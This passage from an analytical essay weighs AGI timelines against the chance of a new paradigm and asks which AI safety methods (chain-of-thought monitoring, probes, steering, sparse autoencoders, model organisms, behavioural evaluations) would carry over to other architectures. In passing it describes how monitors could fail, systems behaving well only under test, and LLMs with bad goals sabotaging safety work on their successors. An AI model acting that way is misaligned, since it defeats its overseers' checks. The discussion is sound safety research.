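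Bigger ideas may need a lot of compute before anyone can tell that they are good. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested key innovations from those years at small scale and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the gap seems to arise because the transformer's advantage over earlier networks grows with size. A researcher with only a few chips could therefore test an equally important successor to the transformer and see little improvement. A compute shortage would hinder the search for successors of that kind, but not for any that work well at small scale.

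A shortage of data is different, because it would push companies to try new methods, such as systems that learn from video, as LeCun's do, or from much less data, as people do. It is also doubtful whether this counts as a delay with current methods intact, because if LLMs stall for want of more text than humanity has written, that is a shortcoming of LLMs.

Money doesn't seem to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as its test case. Lenders provided or committed nearly $50 billion for a programme announced when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, a chip supplier, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt, and Google gave similar support to the data centres. But the lenders are relying on future revenue, so a loss of confidence could still stop construction.

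An investment bust would probably follow disappointing models, so it is more likely if AGI needs a new paradigm. A bust is therefore a poor example of a delay unrelated to methods, unless it began with something like a general financial crisis. It would cut the budget for large experiments but leave the chips in place, and it might free up researchers. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has argued that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years because companies stopped publishing their research and LLMs drew attention away from other ideas. If he is right, a bust could help the search for a new paradigm.

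The effect of regulation depends on what governments restrict. A cap on large training runs would delay LLMs directly but leave small experiments legal. Byrnes says campaigns to pause AI focus so heavily on LLMs that researchers working on other approaches can present themselves as allies. He also thinks governments would find it nearly impossible to police people who play with toy models and publish the results. A ban on algorithmic research alone would leave large training runs legal. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the fact that many past improvements are worth more at larger scale as moderate evidence against such bans. A pause on both compute and research would hold back the search for a new paradigm, but it would also be the hardest to enforce.

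A war over Taiwan would be the most abrupt cause of delay. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips there, and replacing its factories would take at least four to five years, Epoch's estimate for building a new one. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Losing the supply of new chips would therefore slow progress quickly. Existing chips would keep running, but researchers with unconventional ideas would have to compete for them with armies and existing customers. The war would delay both LLMs and most of their possible successors.

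Slow adoption matters only if "transformative" refers to what AI has done to the economy or to science, rather than what it could do. Hospitals, courts and factories might take until 2040 to reorganise around an LLM from 2030. That would be a late world by the economic definition, even though it involved no new paradigm. Researchers would have had ten extra years to look for one, with help from very capable AI. But the dangerous system might have existed since 2030, so for safety it makes more sense to date that world by capability. Adoption has also been fast where AI is useful. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

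The baseline's 20% still seems about right if we count only technical delays. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, predicts when AI will be able to replace a leading AI company's whole programming staff. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), forecaster Brendan Halstead gives an 80% chance that this happens by January 2035. The other 20% includes worlds where LLMs fall short, but transformative AI may also take a few years longer than automated programming. The group's forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Most of any increase from 20% to 50% would therefore have to come from the chance of delays caused by politics, war or finance.

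### A successor within a few years

Scott Alexander's May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten disputes the other number. He wrote it for people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and conclude that it must be far away.

His argument begins with the Lindy rule's median waits of nine years for a successor to the transformer and sixteen for one to deep learning. The distribution has a long tail. If the median wait is *a* years, the probability of a successor within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*), which reaches 25% at *t* = *a*/3, or three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. Someone sure that LLMs will fail should therefore still give a 25% chance to a suitable discovery by about 2029 or 2031, close to the dates that believers in LLMs give for AGI.

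He also argues that the gap between discovery and use could be shorter for a new paradigm. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres. A laboratory that committed to a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

Finally, he expects the laboratories to switch quickly. If scaling LLMs stopped working, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have. One of these would succeed, and progress would resume from where LLMs had left off, at about the same rate. If he is right, AI would arrive barely later in a world that needs a new paradigm than in one that doesn't, so its late arrival would be little evidence that a new paradigm was needed.

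The arithmetic in the first step is sound. The baseline's 70% chance of late arrival assumes that AI needs one discovery the size of deep learning and becomes transformative three years after it. If AI became transformative immediately after that discovery, the Lindy rule would give 62%. For a discovery the size of the transformer, the chance is 56% with the three-year lag and 47% without it. Getting down to 40% requires a transformer-sized discovery, almost no lag, and somewhat faster progress than the Lindy rule predicts, which Alexander does expect.

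The other steps are weaker. The rule estimates the wait for some successor, and the first one may not be enough. The data centres exist, but their chips have evolved to suit transformers. And if good ideas can be recognised only at scale, the laboratories may need several very expensive trials to find the right one. As a precedent, the field was wrong until 2022 about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, partly because finding the mistake required many large training runs. Finding the right idea could take a few months if it is among the first tried, but one to three years seems a safer guess.

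### Byrnes's sudden jump

Byrnes thinks a new method could go from obscurity to superintelligence in less than two years. He regards the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as one fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated across many similar units. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describe the rest of the body, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack, and that companies are compensating for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

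He guesses from this that a brain-like system would need about a thousandth of the compute that went into the leading LLM of 2022, so that somebody could train it on something like a single gaming graphics card. He also guesses that once it did anything that looked like a step towards AGI, only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate it from superintelligence. His reason is that LLMs get human-level knowledge easily by imitating human text, whereas a system that works everything out for itself has to do most of the hard work before its results look impressive. AlphaZero, for example, had to work its way up to the level of a skilled player, and then surpassed it with little further work.

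Byrnes responded in 2025 to the objection that someone would already have found such an algorithm. He argued that the Riemann hypothesis might have an elegant proof even though no one has found one, despite a million-dollar prize. That point is fair, but his view of LLMs as ordinary research tools, comparable to a good search engine, is harder to accept now that LLMs seem to be speeding up programming at the companies that build them.

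Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to him that before anyone has the complete method, somebody will have a worse version of it. He argues that companies will combine that version with LLMs, so the new method will partly join the existing trend. He also expects that someone with a huge cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either, since modern LLMs took many years to build even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

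Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took years to pass through the human range, and he estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more compute. He expects a transition of six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help a brain-like system at all, because a person who repeated whatever she heard would learn less. He compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt responds with the good point that those programs already played quite well, so the comparison suggests that LLMs will automate a lot of human work before the new method overtakes them.

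In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes returns to the dispute and argues that, leaving aside better data and hardware-specific tuning, LLM learning algorithms have become only about ten times more efficient since the transformer arrived. If a field finds its few big ideas quickly and has no long tail of small ones, a new method might mature quickly. Byrnes doesn't regard this as strong evidence, and the argument depends on his belief that the new method will need little compute. If the method needs a lot of compute, the same history supports Greenblatt's position, because the biggest idea took years and enormous computers to show its full value.

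However, premise 1 depends on when the next paradigm arrives, and a sudden arrival need not be early. In 2025 Byrnes put the next paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Spreading the probability evenly over that range puts a little over 70% of it in 2036 or later, almost exactly the baseline figure. His scenario could still weaken premise 1, because if the successor needs hardly any compute, a chip shortage or a cap on training runs would delay LLMs without delaying the successor.

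### How much AI research AI now does

AI itself could make a successor paradigm arrive sooner. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates how much faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. At the low end of the evidence, a study by the testing group METR found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks the study understated the effect. At the high end, an April survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4 times. Kokotajlo's median estimate is 2. He expects the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, to double every five months, and he takes a speedup of 20 as the point where AI could replace the programmers. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4¼ doublings, or 21 months, and would be reached in spring 2028. Starting from METR's lowest figure would add only about two years.

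Finding a new paradigm depends less on faster programming than on what forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. The update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. That is impressive, but a bet on a new paradigm is among the hardest decisions in the field to check, since testing it may take years and a data centre.

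Compute also limits what extra researchers can do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) projects that research output will rise 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, but only if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that automating more of coding helps less and less as a company runs short of compute for experiments. A million automated researchers with too few chips would have good reason to look for methods they could test with little compute, and this may be the most likely way for a compute-light successor to appear.

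If LLMs do find the successor, it may be unclear which kind of world we are in. LLMs that speed up research this much could already count as transformative. Current methods would then have sufficed by definition, even if a new paradigm followed within a year or two. In that case, early worlds would contain many more paradigm changes than the baseline allows.

### The calculation again

The table keeps the 30% starting probability that AI needs a new paradigm and changes only the chances of late arrival.

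| Case | Late if current methods suffice | Late if AI needs a new paradigm | New paradigm needed, among late worlds | New paradigm needed, among early worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 70% | 60% | 14% |
| Delays hold back current methods | 50% | 70% | 37.5% | 20% |
| A successor comes soon | 20% | 40% | 46% | 24% |
| Both | 50% | 40% | 26% | 34% |
| One delay holds back everything | 50% | 81% | 41% | 14% |

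Either objection alone weakens premise 1 but does not defeat it. Together, they push the probability of a new paradigm given late AI below its starting value of 30%, which makes a new paradigm more likely if AI arrives early than if it arrives late.

The fourth row, however, oddly assumes that delays hold back LLMs but don't affect their successor at all. A war or a general pause would hold back both. Suppose such an event has a 37.5% chance of making any otherwise early world late. It raises the chance of late arrival from 20% to 50% if current methods suffice, and from 70% to 81% if they don't, which gives the last row. The early figure stays at 14% because the event removes the same fraction of both kinds of early world. The late figure falls towards 30% as the event becomes more likely but never goes below it, so delays that affect all methods equally weaken the correlation without reversing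 it.

A reversal therefore requires a delay that slows LLMs but not their successor. The obvious candidate is a compute shortage combined with something like Byrnes's AGI that runs on a gaming card. Both are possible, but only a minority expect such an AGI, even among people who expect a new paradigm, and Greenblatt's objections to it are strong.

Exposure, the extra time for finding a successor, also changes the fourth row. Adding the halved Lindy figures used earlier brings the row to 51% for late worlds and 44% for early ones, which narrowly restores premise 1. If the delay limits the search so much that late worlds get no more chances than early ones, the late figure is only 37% and the reversal stands.

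More moderate inputs seem closer to the truth. If there is a 20% chance that a war, pause or crash delays everything, and otherwise a 20% chance that AI arrives late if current methods suffice and a 55% chance if they don't, then 43% of late worlds need a new paradigm, compared with 19% of early ones. The late share is still more than twice the early share, but it is no longer a majority.

### What would tell the cases apart

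The most useful measure to watch is progress per unit of compute, rather than progress per year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, with algorithms held fixed, ten times more training compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8 times. If progress slows around 2029 but each tenfold increase in compute still yields roughly that gain, the cause is a shortage of chips rather than a limit of LLMs. If compute keeps growing but yields much less, the method is reaching its limits. Kokotajlo, who is generally skeptical of claims about such limits, names learning on the job and learning from little data as two plausible gaps in current methods. If both gaps remain after several more years of well-funded work, that would be evidence that the limits are real.

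A stall would also test Alexander's prediction that laboratories will have something new working at full scale within months, on the machines they already own. If trials failed for two or three years, the chance that AI arrives late, given that it needs a new paradigm, would return to near 70%.

Weak early versions of brain-like methods would be useful evidence in the dispute between Byrnes and Greenblatt. Greenblatt's view implies that these methods will first appear as useful additions to LLMs or as expensive systems on large clusters. Byrnes expects almost nothing visible until shortly before the end, so the absence of early versions is only weak evidence against him. A small system that learned a language or a trade from scratch on a few graphics cards would be strong evidence for Byrnes.

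Whether automated research leads to a new paradigm depends more on the size of its discoveries than on their number. Thousands of AI-found improvements to the transformer would bring transformative AI closer without changing the paradigm. If a leading company adopted even one AI-found discovery at level 3 before 2030, that would be stronger evidence than any of the forecasts that new paradigms can arise outside late worlds.

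## How much safety research on today's models would survive a change

Under the moderate inputs above, 43% of late worlds have a new paradigm. According to premise 2, safety research on today's models would lose value in those worlds. This is clearly true of some research. A label for one neuron in one model is worthless once nobody runs that model, which happens whenever a company retires an old one. But much safety research consists of methods and questions, which may be useful for quite different systems.

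### What each method needs

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the most fragile method. Usually another LLM reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which only works if the model reasons in words and those words reflect what it goes on to do. A level 2 network such as Mamba can still write out its reasoning. But a company could end the practice with a change no bigger than level 1, by letting a transformer pass lists of numbers instead of words from one step of its reasoning to the next. Nothing would lead a level 3 system that had never learned from human writing to reason in English. Many near-term safety plans rely on readable reasoning, so a fairly small change could disrupt them.

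Other methods use a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, for example to detect whether a statement is true when the model is giving a false answer. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to the activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. Sparse decomposition, usually with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

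*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and each *f* measures how strongly that concept is present. Researchers train the autoencoder to keep both the error and the sum of the *f*s small, which pushes most of the *f*s to zero. All these methods need a neural network but not any particular kind, so they could in principle survive a level 4 change. At level 5 there are no activations to read, although a system of explicit rules might be readable without them.

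Researchers also study "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of a small LLM, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Such training can also make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Three attention heads, which are parts of a transformer's attention layers, ranked among the five most important in every copy. When the researchers replaced the contributions of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance copy, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. The list of heads would not apply to a system without attention, but the experiment would still make sense for any system that learns from examples.

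One version of honesty training teaches a model to confess, at the end of a task, to any shortcuts it took. This also requires a system that people can train and that can talk.

Behavioural evaluations need only a system's inputs and outputs. Testers put the system in a situation, such as one where it could cheat unnoticed, and record what it does. Some work on AI control, which tries to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI could do, assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer.

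| Method | What it needs | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Readable reasoning that reflects the system's decisions | Possibly level 1, very probably level 3 |
| Probes, steering, sparse decomposition | Activations of a trained network | Level 5 |
| Model organisms, honesty training | A system that people can train | Level 5, if the system doesn't learn |
| Behavioural evaluations | Inputs and outputs | Nowhere, but testers may have to rewrite the tests |

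The last column covers only whether anyone could still use the method. A method can run on a new system and still give misleading answers.

### The case for transfer

Some safety researchers think most safety work on LLMs would keep much of its value even if the first AI capable of taking over were not an LLM. They assume that the new system would be at least as capable as today's LLMs but not wildly superhuman, and that people could train it to do specific things.

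Some of today's safety research would carry over directly. Testers could run their existing behavioural evaluations, and the software that automates them, on the new system. Sparse decomposition might also carry over, because no task needs everything a general AI knows, so only a few components should matter at a time in any such system. People would also find a few active components easier to follow than thousands. And if different systems learn similar concepts, researchers could interpret an unfamiliar component by translating it into LLM terms.

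Experimental designs would carry over, and the questions they address would still be worth asking, though the old findings might be wrong for the new system. For example, researchers have trained a model to have a hidden objective and then challenged other teams to find it. They have also put models in training environments with exploitable loopholes to see whether learning to cheat there leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. Once someone has designed such an experiment, an LLM coding assistant could probably do most of the work of repeating it on another architecture.

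Safety research that made LLMs trustworthy would be indirectly valuable even if none of its findings applied to the next paradigm. LLMs already speed up programming at AI companies, so they will probably help to design, train and test whatever replaces them. An LLM with bad goals could sabotage safety work on its successor or try to pass its goals on. A trustworthy one could monitor the successor and help people study it, but it would also have to try its hardest on work that nobody can easily check, and avoid declaring the successor safe too early.

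Better-behaved LLMs would also be more useful to people who only want to build the successor quickly. This is a familiar objection to safety research in general, and it doesn't seem any stronger here.

The indirect route seems to me the stronger half of the case, and it is largely missing from premise 2. This route is weakest if a brain-like method arrives as suddenly as Byrnes expects, because LLMs might then have little part in the work, and LLM monitors would be watching something far more capable than themselves.

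### When the same test measures something else

The people who make this case also raise the main objection to it, which is that other systems may generalise differently from LLMs. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering LLMs might predict nothing about the behaviour of another kind of AI. A model organism might also be less realistic if the new system would naturally go wrong in a different way from the one researchers trained into it. And a system better at recognising tests could behave well only during them.

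Results can be fragile even among LLMs. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained models to misbehave and then to behave well again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated topics, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared once the new study controlled for response length. If response length can mislead researchers studying LLMs, they should expect more such mistakes with a new kind of model.

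LLMs may also be unusually easy to work with. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* points out that they can talk and have learned about human knowledge and values long before they are capable enough to take over. Honesty training can therefore draw on the model's existing concept of honesty. A system that learned mainly from video or games might lack that concept, and the same training could teach it to say whatever the tester can't disprove.

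This objection weakens behavioural evaluations most, though they looked like the safest entry in the table. Researchers could respond by training versions of the new system to have a known trait and checking whether the old test identifies them. That would let researchers keep using many tests, but it takes time and works only for traits they know how to train in.

### Experiments on other kinds of network

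Researchers have tried several of these methods on networks other than the standard transformer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) covers two recurrent networks, Mamba and RWKV. Its closest comparison is between a Mamba model and a transformer that each have about 3 billion weights and were pretrained on the same data.

Researchers made eleven "quirky" model versions that answered correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and made systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, to see whether they could recover the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One standard probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the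 transformer, and a simpler probe scored 0.78 and 0.75. Detectors for a model's unreliable mode did slightly worse on Mamba. One, for example, scored 0.79 on Mamba and 0.84 on the transformer.

Steering was somewhat weaker on Mamba, where it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 for the transformer. It had very little effect on flattery in either model. Overall, these methods lost little effectiveness in the move to level 2. The experiment didn't cover circuits, which are step-by-step accounts of how a network's parts produce a behaviour.

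For *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small transformer and a small Mamba model, then searched for the Mamba feature that best matched each transformer feature across a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The average correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 between two transformers that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same transformer. So only about 0.02 of the 0.07 difference between the same-transformer and cross-architecture results came from the change of architecture.

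The same team also compared individual neurons and found almost no similarity. The neuron labels that Mowshowitz welcomed would therefore be of little use after even a level 2 change, though researchers could rerun the labelling. The features that matched best were mostly simple ones, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and anything like a feature for deception would presumably be complex. But the circuit that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text had much the same structure in both models, except that Mamba stored information about each token one position later.

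Other experiments gave more mixed results. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers two hybrids, which run attention and Mamba-style layers side by side. In tests of factual recall, steering the attention part helped a lot, while steering the Mamba part helped only marginally. Steering had little effect on Mamba2, which has no attention. In tests of using information from the prompt, steering the Mamba part made both hybrids worse, although steering also hurt one of the ordinary transformers. The method was designed for attention heads, so the researchers had to choose which parts of Mamba to treat as equivalent, and the match may have been poor.

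Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over many steps, whereas an ordinary LLM writes from left to right. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models. They had to make two new design choices: which positions in a half-blank text to learn from, and how to steer a model that revises its text repeatedly. Steering then often worked better than in LLMs. On a scale that combines how strongly a concept appears with how fluent the text is, the best result in the last layer they tested was 0.38 for the diffusion model Dream and −0.02 for the LLM Qwen.

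Most adaptations have needed some new research like this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, notes that the field's classic methods focus almost entirely on transformers and that many don't directly apply to recurrent networks. The method in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) was built for Mamba and also steers related models, but nobody knows whether it would work on other architectures.

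None of these systems goes beyond level 2. They all learned from human text by gradient descent, which may be why the methods carried over so well. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes that simple probes succeed because of constraints in the architecture. If that is right, probes could fail on a new design without those constraints, even if it learned the same things.

### Carrying a finished tool across

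In the experiments so far, researchers mostly rebuilt each tool inside the new model. A more ambitious approach is to build a tool in one model and translate it into another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried this on all 110 ordered pairs of eleven transformers, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. For each pair, they showed both models the same prompts, fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and used the map to carry over a "refusal direction", a vector that makes a model refuse requests.

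They measured success as

recovery = (*E*carried − *E*none) / (*E*own − *E*none),

where *E* is the refusal rate on harmless requests with the carried vector, with no vector, or with the target model's own vector. If a model normally refuses none of these requests, refuses 80% with its own vector and 32% with the carried one, recovery is 40%.

The result depended strongly on the prompts used to fit the map. With ordinary questions, recovery averaged 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%, so the carried vector worked as well as the model's own. With only school mathematics problems, recovery was 2%. A second tool, which picks out correct answers, recovered 16% of its benefit on one science test with the general map and 88% after the researchers added relevant prompts.

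They explain this with a coverage score *c*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the tool lies in directions along which the prompts vary. If the two models' activations are linearly related, the angle *θ* between the carried tool and the target's own satisfies

sin *θ* ≤ *κ*√(1 − *c*²),

where *κ* is at least 1 and depends on the tool and the pair of models. The general map had a coverage of 0.88 for refusal, which in the best case, *κ* = 1, allows an error of about 28 degrees. The extra prompts raised coverage to 0.995 and cut the possible error to about 6 degrees.

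Earlier attempts had mixed results. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Syed in which mapped vectors changed behaviour about as much as random ones. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal in which translated vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time and native ones 68.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a sycophancy vector, translated from Llama to Qwen through a shared dictionary of features, produced very similar behaviour in both models.

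All these models were transformers, so the high figures are weak evidence about a level 3 change. The coverage result does suggest that such a change would require inputs that both systems can process, including examples of the situations where the tool matters. Harmful requests are easy to collect, but examples of a very capable system deceiving its makers are not. A map fitted without those examples might miss the deception that a lie detector is meant to catch.

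Transferring a tool from one model to another isn't always worth the effort either. Armstrong and colleagues could build a refusal vector directly in the target model from the same 32 prompts and get 97% of the full effect. In that case, the main thing that transferred was the knowledge that one vector can control refusal.

### Whether different networks learn the same things

Translating between very different systems would be much easier if all capable AIs came to represent the world in the same way. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks trained on images and networks trained on text converge towards one statistical model of reality as they become more capable.

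Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in the evidence. Common measures of similarity give higher scores to wider networks even when there is no real relationship. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper networks. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the pairing of images and texts many times, measured how similar the networks looked by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level.

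They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they measured similarity by overall geometry. It stayed near 0.85 when they measured local agreement, which is how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. More capable language models therefore agree increasingly with vision models on which items are alike, but not on how far apart they are.

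The pattern also held for large enough networks trained on video. This mildly encouraging result is the closest available evidence on the kind of level 3 change LeCun wants. However, a probe or a linear map may need more than a shared list of neighbours.

The correction is still disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the overall trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match over many layers, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more philosophical criticism that agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations, and suggests that a better test would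 look at what a system does with its representations.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports the most worrying results for safety. It found that language models agree mainly in the stages that process the input, before they settle on an answer, and that they agree most on hard problems where their reasoning fails. Untrained networks with random weights looked more alike than trained ones, so a good part of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. A new paradigm would remove that part. Researchers might then be able to carry over tools that detect what a system is looking at, but not tools that detect what it plans to do, which safety needs more.

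### Does progress on small problems add up?

Whether safety research survives a change of paradigm also depends on what kind of field it is. Two safety researchers disagreed about this in an online exchange. The one who doubts that research will transfer thinks a field with a big, hard central problem makes real progress only when somebody solves that problem. On this view, if the current paradigm can't solve it, progress on that paradigm's smaller subproblems is unlikely to carry over to a paradigm that can.

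The other, more optimistic researcher replied that many fields have no such structure. In medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess, most work consists of small improvements that combine easily. The same is true of making AI more capable, where one group can improve the training data while another improves attention or the optimiser. Even a larger change such as Mamba can reuse many components of earlier designs.

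Suppose a field has made five independent improvements of 20% each. Together they multiply performance by 1.2⁵, or about 2.49. If a new paradigm makes one of them useless, the other four still multiply performance by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, which keeps 72% of the gain. But if the method works only with all five parts, losing one could eliminate the whole gain.

The sceptic accepted that deep learning progresses in small steps, but said this is because it has already solved its central problem. The optimist answered that many people in deep learning didn't recognise at the time that the problem had been solved, and some still don't. People in AI safety may be equally unable to tell whether theirs has been, so it can be reasonable to bet on an existing paradigm that doesn't obviously suffice.

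They also disagreed about when a change would matter. The sceptic considered it extremely obvious that a paradigm change would overturn today's safety methods at some point before superintelligence. AI might be doing most of the research by then, but people would still need to recognise work that generalises to the new paradigm. Otherwise they could accept "slop", flawed research that passes a quick review. The optimist thought people could hand over the work once they had good evidence of an AI's judgement, even if they couldn't assess every result themselves. Careful use of current methods, the optimist thought, might reduce the risk from handing over to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%. Companies could also deliberately stay with deep learning to keep their safety tools working, even if another method were more competitive. The sceptic agreed that somebody could try this but thought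 it very unlikely.

A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion gave an example that supports both sides. When designing a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out the requirements, such as which tools the robot must hold, and even the best design fails if those are wrong. Over the history of robotics, though, the bottleneck has moved from gearboxes to processors and motors, and more recently to vision and batteries, and the earlier improvements stayed useful.

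The optimist is probably right about evaluations, monitoring and security, which are layers of protection that can improve separately. The sceptic has a better case on how to give a system goals that stay safe as it becomes far more capable. Nobody has a method that clearly works, so it is hard to say which of today's partial results would be part of one. The comparison with capabilities research also makes safety research look better than it should, because capabilities researchers can check on a benchmark whether an old improvement still helps a new model, while safety researchers often have no such benchmark.

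### What 40% would mean

Some safety research on today's models would survive a change of paradigm much better than other research, and a single figure for how much transfers doesn't show those differences. A figure of 40% could mean that every result keeps 40% of its value, or that 40% of the work keeps all of its value and the rest keeps none.

The next table shows how such an average could arise. The shares of effort are invented, and the transfer figures are rough guesses based on the evidence above.

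| Kind of work | Share of effort | Transfer at level 2 | At level 3 | At level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 20% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Activations | 30% | 70% | 35% | 5% |
| Experiments on trained models | 30% | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| Behavioural evaluations | 20% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 81% | about 40% | 16% |

Only the level 2 column has direct experimental support, and even that comes from small models. On these guesses, premise 2 is weak at level 2, moderately strong at level 3 and very strong at level 5. The illustrative 25% at the start was probably a little low for level 3, particularly since the table leaves out the indirect value of trustworthy LLMs. A portfolio would do worse with more chain-of-thought work and better with more model organisms.

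A 40% transfer also differs from a 40% recovery in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. A lie detector that kept 40% of its advantage over guessing might be nearly useless to people who needed to rely on it. But researchers might still be able to reuse the method behind a tool that stopped working completely.

For methods, time saved is a better measure. Suppose a method took three years to invent for LLMs and would take six months to adapt to their successor. Adapting it would save two and a half years, or 83%, compared with starting from nothing. That would help a lot if the new paradigm takes several years to become dangerous, as Greenblatt expects. If it became dangerous within three months, the adapted method would arrive too late to help.

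## Whether theories of agents apply to any architecture

A theorem about agents is informative only about systems that meet its conditions, and those conditions can be very demanding. Premise 3 may therefore be less safe than it looks. It looks like the safest of the four premises because a theorem about every possible agent would not need adapting to a new kind of AI, whereas researchers would have to adapt most of today's safety methods.

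### What makes a result architecture-agnostic

A policy is a rule that picks an action, given everything the system has observed and done so far. A result is architecture-agnostic if it has the form

for every policy that meets condition *C*, conclusion *Q* holds,

where *C* concerns only the system's behaviour. Some results are about reasoners instead, and then *C* concerns the probabilities that a reasoner assigns. In both cases the inner workings don't matter.

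We can test whether a result is architecture-agnostic by imagining a neural network and an enormous set of hand-written rules that behave identically. An architecture-agnostic result applies to both or to neither. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem passes this test, but the finding that probes can recover correct answers from Mamba's activations does not, because the hand-written rules have no activations.

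A result that passes will survive even a level 5 change, but it may still be of no use. For example, a theorem about agents with unlimited memory doesn't apply to any machine people can build. So we also have to ask whether real systems at least roughly meet *C*, and whether *Q* still roughly holds when they only roughly meet it. The answers differ a lot among three of the best-known results, which concern an agent's preferences, its beliefs and its knowledge of its environment.

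### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes how somebody could exploit it. Say the agent owns A and $100. It accepts a trader's offer to swap A for C, then C for B, both at no charge. Finally, the trader offers to return A in exchange for B and $1. The agent prefers A to B, so it pays, and it now owns A and $99. If it would pay $1 for each swap, every round costs $3, and after 33 rounds it has A and $1.

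An agent with a utility function *u* can't have these preferences, because *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A) is impossible. Other money pumps target agents that violate the other axioms of expected utility theory. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
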